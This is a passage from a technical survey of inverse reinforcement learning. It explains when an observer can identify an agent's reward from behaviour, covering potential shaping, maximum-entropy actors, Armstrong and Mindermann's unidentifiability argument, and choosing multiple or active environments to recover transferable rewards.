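[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

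Take an environment with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. From A, "right" leads to B. From B, "right" leads to the exit and earns 1, which is the only reward. In both states, "up" leaves the agent where it is. Let Φ(B) = 2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The last two columns of the table give the total for taking the action once and acting as well as possible afterwards.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | True total | Shaped total |
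|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, up | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B, right | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, up | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Both totals at B fall by 2, which is the potential of B, and the totals at A do not change, so "right" remains the better action in both states. Yet the two reward functions suggest very different agents. One wants to leave through the exit, while the other enjoys the move out of A and dislikes the exit, but leaves because staying in B would be worse.

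The difference matters once the dynamics change. Suppose that "right" at A now leaves the agent at A, while "up" leads to B. An agent with the true reward goes up, then exits, for a total of 0.9. An agent with the shaped reward still gets 1.8 for every "right" at A, so it chooses "right" forever and collects 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, whereas going up and exiting would earn it −0.9.

This failure depends on the observer attaching the reward to the state and the action. If the observer had stored the potential itself and recalculated the shaping terms from the state each step actually reaches, a slip would earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the agent would head for the exit. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that shaping terms calculated this way preserve the optimal policies in every environment. But "right" at A always led to B in the original environment,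 so the observer cannot tell from behaviour there whether the 1.8 is a reward for choosing "right" or for reaching B.

### One free number per state

An optimal actor reveals only which action is best. A noisily rational actor reveals more, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much it costs. Cao and colleagues study the maximum causal entropy model, in which the actor values varied behaviour as well as reward. A number λ sets how much it values variety, and 1/λ plays the part of the reliability β. They prove that the reward functions that produce a given policy π are exactly

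r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

where E[v(s′) | s, a] is the average of v over the states that may follow. The observer can choose any function v, and each choice gives one reward function. For that reward function, v(s) is the total that the actor can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus for variety. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so for this kind of actor shaping accounts for all the ambiguity.

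The hard part of the proof is to show that v equals this expected total. Let g be the difference between the two in each state. The equations for the best policy imply that the smallest value of g is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, since γ is below 1. They also imply that the largest value of g is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero in every state.

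Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per square has 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per square, or 300 in total. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each square.

The fork between kitchen and garden has three states and therefore three free numbers. Suppose the actor turns left, into the kitchen, three times in four, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. These three reward functions predict exactly that:

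| Explanation | Turning left | Turning right | Each moment in the kitchen | Each moment in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers turning left | −0.29 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Dislikes the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

Setting v to zero gives the first row, which is the logarithm of each action's probability. This row is also the reward centroid for this kind of actor, which is why the centroid tends to repeat old actions. If the kitchen and garden swapped sides, an actor described by the first row would still turn left three times in four, while actors described by the other two rows would turn right that often.

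Some predictions about new circumstances are still safe. If someone adds a known penalty to one action without changing the dynamics, every reward function that the theorem allows implies the same response, because the shaping terms still cancel. Rawat and Rust cite work in economics that identifies such predictions. The Danish car tax from the first section is a harder case to the extent that a lower tax also changes how the used-car market evolves.

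In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues described a further ambiguity that arises when the reward can also depend on the next state. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action does not change the actor's behaviour as long as the average reward stays the same. This kind of actor values a ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100 as much as a certain payment of 1.

With limited data the observer also has to estimate the policy, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how errors in that estimate affect the inferred reward. The inferred reward is most sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If an action has a true probability of 1% and the observer estimates 2%, the logarithm of the probability changes by 0.69, which is more than if the observer had estimated 80% for an action with a true probability of 50%. The paper's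 guarantees apply to one reward in the feasible set, chosen by least squares, because data from a single environment cannot identify the true reward, however much the observer collects.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer can shrink the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Shaping must then add the same amount for every action in a state, so the average potential of the next state must also be the same for every action. When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, any two states that the actor can reach in one step from the same state must have equal potential. If these equalities connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

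Whether an observer can tell two goals apart can depend on the environment. Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every turn. Each move changes the colour of its square, so all the squares it can reach next have the same colour. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a potential of 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones adds 0.9 to the reward of every white square and −1 to that of every black one. A piece with these rewards therefore behaves exactly like a piece with zero reward everywhere. If the rules also allowed staying put, the first piece would stay on white squares and the observer could tell the two apart.

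As Rawat and Rust report, Kuno Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that full recovery under the maximum-entropy model requires the graph of states and moves to be coverable and aperiodic. Coverability is a condition on which states the actor can reach, and aperiodic means that the moves follow no fixed pattern such as the alternation of colours. Cao and colleagues generalise this result and the AIRL theorem of Fu, Luo and Levine, giving necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that do not depend on the action.

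At the fork, the assumption rules out the first row of the table and shows that a moment in the kitchen is worth 0.12 more than one in the garden. It leaves open whether the agent likes the kitchen or dislikes the garden. Behaviour contradicts the assumption when no reward of this form fits, but no behaviour can confirm it, because the logarithm of the policy, used as a reward, always fits as well.

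A deadline helps in a different way. The last choice before it cannot affect later rewards, so its odds reflect immediate reward alone. The odds one step earlier also reflect how good the next states are, so the observer can compare those states using the change in odds between the two steps. Cao and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the reward from such behaviour when the reward stays the same over time.

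If the reward may change at every step, the deadline no longer helps, since each state has a new free number at each step. Twenty steps on the 10-by-10 grid leave 2,000 free numbers. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each constant reward over as many steps as it can explain, and then starts a new one. They prove that the result has the fewest possible changes. They also search for the reward that needs the fewest features. Preferring simple rewards can help here because the observer already knows how the actor plans.

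### Continuous states and actions

Most of these proofs count states, which doesn't work for a robot arm that can take any position. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the theory to very general spaces of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and an actor that values variety. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping, ignoring differences on state-action pairs whose total probability is zero. For instance, the reward for one exact joint angle could be anything if the arm has no chance of stopping there.

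They also study rewards built as weighted sums of known features. Some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour, such as adding 1 to both the kitchen and garden weights at the fork. They prove that the set of undetectable changes depends on the environment, the features and the starting state, but not on the actor's true weights. An experimenter can therefore work out, before anyone acts, which changes will be undetectable in an environment. For the combinations of weights that do affect behaviour, the squared error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves it. More demonstrations give no information about the other combinations.

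### When the actor's rationality is unknown

Every theorem so far assumes the observer knows how the actor turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It defines a planner as the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the actor's skill, habits and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

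Any reward function can form one half of the split, because the other half could be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Four ways of splitting the policy are particularly important in their argument:

- The actor wants nothing and behaves as it does regardless.
- The actor wants to do exactly what it does, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
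- The actor wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The actor wants the opposite of what it really wants, and its planner is reversed too.

The last split works for actors with any mixture of skill and bias. Suppose a chess player loses because of a weakness in the endgame. In the reversed account, the player is trying to lose, and the weakness usually helps but occasionally spoils the attempt by producing a stronger move. Both accounts predict every move the player makes.

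Unlike the ambiguities above, this one may remain even after observing behaviour in other environments, because the reversed planner can be paired with the reversed reward in each of them.

Acting on someone's behalf without knowing their reward function can lead to large losses. Suppose a helper must choose between the kitchen and the garden for someone else, and knows only that each moment in either place is worth between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, either choice risks a loss of 18, because an endless stay could be worth −9 in the chosen place and 9 in the other. Tossing a coin cuts the greatest expected loss to 9. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for every policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the greatest possible loss, so no policy can do better than this in general.

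#### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy with a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra instructions, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
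2. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into any of the first three splits. These are therefore about as simple as a split can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed account is about as simple as the true one.

How much "a few extra instructions" matters depends on the prior. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program, so a difference of only ten bits produces odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. They exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, be short to write, though how to define a reasonable language is an old open problem.

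They offer evidence, but no proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the first three splits. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a human planner would have to include many such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, across cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. If the true pair were not much more complex, simplicity might rule out the actor who wants nothing, but it would not rule out the reversed account.

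*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, compares theories of preferences with theories of physics. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions about everything, it makes no practical difference which one physicists use. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but which one a helper believes will determine whether the helper brings the person coffee or takes it away.

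### What the replies have to assume

Only normative assumptions, about the reward or about what counts as a mistake, can separate such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and errors all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Asking the actor doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. A listener who takes "I'd like some coffee" as evidence of a wish for coffee must already assume that people tend to report their wishes correctly.

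#### Assuming rationality and fixing a reference point

Economists who assume a rational actor commonly deal with the remaining ambiguity by treating the reward for one "anchor" action in each state as known, a method Rawat and Rust describe. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as the theorem of Cao and colleagues leaves undetermined. For example, in a study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get zero reward for stopping, which let them separate the pleasure of the current chapter from the anticipation of later ones.

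The anchor cannot be checked against observed behaviour. If some readers feel guilty about abandoning a story, their reward for stopping is below zero, but a model that anchors it at zero fits their choices perfectly. That model's forecasts for a different pricing scheme may be wrong. The method also works only for readers who plan as the model assumes, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

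#### Learning the biases

Other researchers try to infer a person's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who use Bayes' rule to do this for short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. The method requires a list of possible biases in advance, and a person whose bias is missing from it will seem to have odd preferences instead.

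A more flexible approach represents the planner with a large adjustable model, which starts from noisy rationality and is adjusted until it fits the behaviour of a systematically irrational actor. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. The starting point serves as the normative assumption. It favours planners that are close to rational, so it counts against the reversed planner, which is about as far from rational as a planner can be. Researchers can also train the model of the planner on tasks where they already know the reward, but they must then assume that people plan the same way on tasks where the reward is unknown.

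If the reward is known, researchers can also infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, then used the direction of each serve to infer how the player thought it would affect the chance of winning. This works in tennis because few people would dispute that servers want to win, and because the researchers also restricted the form that the beliefs could take.

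Another proposal treats many biases as good use of limited time and brainpower. For example, someone who plans only three moves ahead may be making the best of a slow brain. This would give the observer principled expectations about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the proposal seems extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

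#### Attributing goals and beliefs together

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that treating something as an agent is a stance an observer can take because it helps with prediction. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) formalise a version of this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An explanation consists of an imagined environment, which stands for the system's beliefs, and a success event, which stands for its goal. The explanation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

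Any deterministic behaviour can be proved to be the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. The proof uses an extreme case in which the system believes that doing anything other than what it actually does would end all chance of success. This description fits a thermostat as well as it fits a person. Random behaviour also has permissible explanations, although they may be trivial, but none makes it uniquely optimal. Optimality for some goal therefore doesn't show whether a system is an agent.

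Goals and beliefs are also hard to separate in less contrived cases. Suppose someone needs to get one message through, and her first attempt has a 90% chance of success, but she gets no confirmation. For a second attempt she can use channel A, which works only if the first attempt succeeded, or channel B, which works only if it failed. She should choose B, because she gains nothing from a second success. An observer who ignored this might conclude that she believes the first attempt failed, although she thinks it probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove a general version: an optimal agent can always act as though it had updated its beliefs both on what it has seen and on not yet having succeeded.

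McGregor and colleagues' framework assumes a finite set of inputs and actions and, in its basic form, no limits on the system's memory or computing power. It separates permissible explanations from impermissible ones but does not rank them. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a major gap, since hardly anyone would find the explanation in the proof useful. They suspect that limits on memory and computation could help show which explanations are better.

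### When the assumed model of the actor is wrong

If an observer's assumption about the actor is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods based on noisy rationality give wrong results when the actor repeats the same kind of mistake. Suppose someone would rather avoid doughnuts but gives in whenever the way to work leads past a bakery. The observer assumes that people choose what they want nine times in ten, and that each slip is independent of the others. Each doughnut then multiplies the odds that the person wants doughnuts by nine, so after five doughnuts the odds are 59,049 times what they were at the start.

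Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the inferred preference even when the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose a cake today is worth 2 to someone, a concert next week is worth 3, and a week's wait halves the value of anything. The wait reduces the concert's value to 1.5, so with β = 1 this person chooses the cake 62% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the cake but assumes γ = 0.9 per week will infer that the concert is worth 1.5 / 0.9 = 1.67, which predicts the same 62%. But if both were available today, the observer would recommend the cake to someone who prefers the concert.

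In other cases no reward function under consideration reproduces the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for this situation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. Up to constant factors,

divergence between actor and learner ≤ divergence between actor and best available reward + a term that shrinks like 1/n

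where n is the number of demonstrations and each reward stands for the behaviour it would produce. More demonstrations reduce only the last term. The learner approaches the best imitation that its model allows, and any remaining difference comes from the model. If the actor's policy is simple but no available reward produces it, they recommend copying the policy directly.

The bound applies to behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. It does not guarantee that the best-fitting reward resembles what the actor wants. In the cake and concert example, the inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly but reverses the actor's preference.

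## Proofs and simulations about behaviour seen in several environments

An agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts, and then stays there. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, but less than x, and so have had no reason to stop there. Amin and Singh (2016) use this example in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that moving the walls can reveal whether the agent also likes y, even though watching it longer in the same maze can't.

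In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, delaying a stay by seven steps reduces its value to 0.9⁷, or 48%, of what it was, so the reward at y must be at least 48% of the reward at x. If the agent in the original maze left y for x when x was three steps away, the reward at y must also be at most 81% of the reward at x. After several environments, the feasible reward set contains only the rewards that fit the behaviour in all of them, so a new environment can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

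Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. Under these assumptions, adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, does not change the agent's behaviour in any environment. They call the resulting ambiguity representational, because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in different units. The all-zero reward is also consistent with the agent's behaviour in every environment. Observing the agent in the right environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity, which they call experimental.

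### An observer who can build any environment

If the observer can choose the dynamics freely, very few environments are enough. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and the worst state by a knockout tournament. Put the states in pairs, and give the agent a choice in each state between staying there and moving to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state of the pair it prefers, and one environment can test all the pairs at once.
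2. Compare every other state with a gamble. The agent can stay where it is forever, or accept a probability α of ending up in the worst state forever and otherwise go to the best. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an agent that stays reveals that its state is worth at least 1 − α. Adjust α for each state and repeat, halving the range of possible values each time.

With 64 states, it takes six environments to identify the best state and six more to identify the worst. Another seven narrow each remaining state's reward to a range of 1/128, for a total of 19. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision.

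A real experimenter can usually move the walls of a maze, but can't make a step in one corner lead to the opposite corner. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an observer with a limited set of environments. In each round, the observer picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the most volume from the feasible reward set, whatever the agent does there. The rule stays close to the best possible strategy because an environment never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier. It needs at most n · ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of the volume that the best strategy is guaranteed to remove with n environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

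They tested the rule on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The observer saw the agent's full policy in each maze. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two rules that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

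### Repeated tasks

People often bring the same concerns to different tasks. Drivers, for example, want to avoid hitting pedestrians both when parking and when overtaking. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore divides the reward into a fixed part, which only the person knows, and a part for the current task, which the machine knows too. The machine proposes a policy for each task. A policy that falls short of the best one by more than ε counts as a surprise, and the person then demonstrates the right behaviour.

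A machine that can choose the tasks needs only one environment, because it can vary the known part of the reward instead of the dynamics. In each state, the person can stay or go to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the task subtracts 0.3 from a state's reward and the person still stays, the person's own reward for that state must be at least 0.3. The machine can search for the rewards of all states at once in this way, so the number of demonstrations depends on the precision required but not on the number of states.

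If someone else chooses the tasks, the machine may never learn the reward. When the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the person again, like the learner in the corridor that always steps forward. Amin and colleagues therefore limit the number of surprises instead. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. Each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the algorithm draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

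2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For ten rewards and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. In the worst case, the number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε), whatever the algorithm.

Even a free choice of task rewards can't compensate for an environment like the corridor, in which actions make no difference.

### When two environments are enough

Most observers have to make do with the environments they find. For the noisy actor of the previous section, who values varied behaviour, each environment leaves one free number per state. If the actor has the same reward in two environments, both must give the same answer:

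λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ E₂[v₂(s′)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two environments. On a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the solution determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains their condition in terms of potential shaping. The observer cannot identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, unless both potentials are trivial.

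Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a simple test. They put the coefficients of the unknowns in a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2S − 1, where S is the number of states.

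The fork between kitchen and garden has three states, so the rank must be 5. If the observer watches the actor at the original fork and again after the kitchen and garden have swapped sides, the rank is only 4. The swap shows whether the actor cares about the rooms or about turning left. But the actor leaves the hallway at once in both layouts, so its behaviour can't show how the rooms compare with the hallway. A third layout, in which turning left means waiting in the hallway and turning right still leads to the kitchen, can show this. The table shows how often each of the three explanations from the previous section predicts that the actor will choose the kitchen.

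| Explanation | Original fork | Sides swapped | Waiting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers turning left | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Likes the kitchen | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Dislikes the garden | 75% | 75% | 16% |

The last column gives the chance of leaving at each moment, which is low because this kind of actor values varied behaviour and only the hallway offers a choice. Together the three layouts determine the reward up to a constant, although distinguishing 23% from 25% would take a lot of data.

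Two actors with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough to reveal that reward, even in one environment. Rolland and colleagues show that this works exactly when a single actor would reveal a reward that depends only on the state. It therefore fails for the chess piece that changes colour at every move, whatever the discount factors.

The environments needn't differ much in principle. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward on a 10-by-10 grid from the behaviour of two actors. One actor's moves went to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time, and the other's did so 40% of the time. They also generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed the rank test.

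In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies from data, and errors in those estimates cause larger errors in the inferred reward when the environments are similar. Suppose each environment restricts the reward to within a distance ε of a line. If the two lines cross at a right angle, the true reward is within 1.4ε of the crossing point. If they cross at 10 degrees, it can be 11ε away, and at 1 degree it can be 115ε away. The rank test passes in all three cases. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angles between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each environment. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both. They prove that the second smallest angle controls how well the inferred reward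 transfers, with larger angles being better.

### Transfer without the full reward

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. A farmer may enjoy sunshine, but the sun shines just as often whatever the farmer does, so no choice on the farm reveals this. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can never recover the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the actor and of everything else. The farmer's enjoyment of sunshine doesn't affect which decisions are right on the farm, and would matter only if the farmer could move somewhere sunnier.

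Rolland and colleagues also ask when an observer can act optimally without fully identifying the reward. Suppose the observer has watched actors in two environments and wants to act in a third. The researchers prove that every reward compatible with the behaviour in the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third if and only if watching an actor in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward.

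Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the actor one extra square. The wind's direction is independent of the actor, so the reward isn't identifiable. After four actors had demonstrated under different wind patterns, further actors added no information, and the inferred reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern. They suspect the number four is related to the number of wind directions.

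In a model of a company's investment decisions, productivity varied independently of the company's choices. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed, yet the observer could still predict behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. When told that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the observer could recover the weights exactly.

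### Differences an environment makes reachable

Suppose a walker's reward is −1 for each stretch of gravel and −5 for each puddle. In one park, every route crosses exactly one puddle, so the walker's choices there show a dislike of gravel but nothing about puddles. An observer might therefore infer a reward of −1 for a puddle and still predict every route correctly. In a second park, the walker can avoid a puddle by crossing two more stretches of gravel. The dry route is better by 3 under the true reward but worse by 1 under the inferred one, so a robot using the inferred reward would lead the walker through the puddle.

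*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Each route has a list of feature totals, and subtracting one route's list from another's gives a feature difference. An environment's span is the set of all combinations of its feature differences. In the first park, the span contains only differences in gravel. If a second environment adds a direction that the first one's span lacks, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

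The proof constructs the wrong reward by adding to the true weights a change perpendicular to the first environment's span, which leaves all comparisons between routes there unaffected. A large enough change reverses a preference in the second environment. In the park, raising the reward for puddles by more than 3 does this.

The differences between environments therefore matter more than their number. A hundred parks with one unavoidable puddle each would reveal no more about attitudes to puddles than one such park. The same problem arises in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far end of the level during training.

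Optimal behaviour in one environment can also rule out more rewards than optimal behaviour in another. Larian and colleagues describe two small grids with the same two kinds of square, where every reward that fits the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit the second don't fit the first. A learner taught in the first grid can therefore act correctly in both, but one taught only in the second may fail in the first. Across 200 random layouts of six squares, some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible rewards and others left a large region.

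#### Demonstrations and comparisons

People can also give feedback by comparing two routes, correcting a route or stopping a robot partway. Larian and colleagues study which kind of feedback shrinks the feasible set most, assuming the person never makes mistakes.

When feedback is limited, demonstrations work best. A single demonstration shows that the chosen route is at least as good as every alternative from the same start, whereas a comparison gives only one inequality. In a small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues measured the size of the feasible set after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, repeating each test 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest set at every amount of feedback. Comparisons came close at 15 to 20 pieces, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off much earlier.

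With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set of possible rewards. Someone who always orders soup never demonstrates a preference between salad and stew, but a direct comparison reveals it. Larian and colleagues prove that all possible comparisons restrict the reward at least as much as all possible demonstrations, and strictly more if the demonstrations leave some such preference open. A second environment can also reveal the preference if it offers salad and stew but no soup. But unlimited comparisons in one environment can't reveal anything outside its span.

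#### A teacher who knows the reward

Larian and colleagues also give a method, HSCOT, for a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it with little feedback. The teacher lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the available environments could provide. HSCOT then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining constraints. It picks individual pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

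HSCOT was tested on 6-by-6 grids and on mazes with lava, using 50 layouts of each and keeping 10 for testing. After HSCOT, the learner's mistakes caused no losses in the unseen grids and almost none in the unseen lava mazes. When a teacher with the same budget chose feedback at random, the learner still had clear losses in both. The random teacher used slightly more environments (for demonstrations in the grids, an average of 5.2 compared with 4.3 for HSCOT), so its disadvantage came from choosing less informative feedback and environments.

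When teaching was random in the lava mazes, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't use HSCOT directly, because working out the constraints requires knowing it.

### Choosing the next environment by information gain

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for inferring an unknown reward from an expert's demonstrations. The observer has a fixed list of environments that share the same reward but have different dynamics, and can ask for a demonstration in any of them. The aim is to find a reward that leads to good behaviour in every environment on the list.

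The method relies on a measure of information. If a small change in some combination of reward weights would greatly change the expert's behaviour in an environment, a demonstration there provides a lot of information about that combination. If the change would have no effect on behaviour, demonstrations there provide none. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Warm up by watching the expert in each environment in turn, until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the next steps.
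2. For each environment, use the current estimate to calculate how much information another demonstration would add about each combination of weights, relative to the information already collected.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the largest relative gain, update the estimate, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the observer has 10 units of information about how the kitchen compares with the garden, but only 1 unit about how the rooms compare with the hallway. One environment would add 2 units to the first comparison, a relative gain of 0.2. Another would add 1 unit to the second comparison, a relative gain of 1. The algorithm chooses the second environment, even though it adds less information in total, because the observer needs that information more.

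Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, so the observer would need a better list.

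#### Tests against other methods

The closest earlier method, from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. It has no guarantee comparable to that of the later method by Villin and colleagues. Its selection step also solves many more planning problems, because the later method reuses policies it has already computed.

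Villin and colleagues compared the two methods with several others in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Round-robin selection takes demonstrations from each environment in turn. Other methods learned from one fixed environment, using IRL, GAIL or behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state. RIME learns a single policy from experts in several environments. Each method got 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the researchers then measured its greatest loss across 1,000 unseen environments. They used two kinds of list, one in which all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree and one in which some were close to each other and some were very different.

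| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

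Choosing environments carefully helped most when the list of environments was uneven. When the environments differed evenly, round-robin selection did about as well as environment design. When every environment on the list revealed the same information about the reward, all the methods performed similarly on those environments, including the ones that only imitated the expert.

The researchers also used 100 random mazes of 49 squares with three possible goals. Without a warm-up, choosing by information gain needed 20 demonstrations to match the result that round-robin selection reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The fivefold reduction therefore comes from the version without a warm-up, which the proof doesn't cover. Villin and colleagues think their warm-up is longer than necessary, but haven't proved that a shorter one is safe.

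The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. An observer who knows that every goal is out of reach can therefore learn from the expert's failure to pursue one.

### Changing an environment to reveal a goal sooner

An observer who only needs to know where someone is going today may be able to redesign a single environment so that the goal shows sooner. This is called goal recognition design. Keren, Gal and Karpas do this by reducing the worst case distinctiveness introduced in the first section, which is the most steps an agent can take on a best route before its goal shows.

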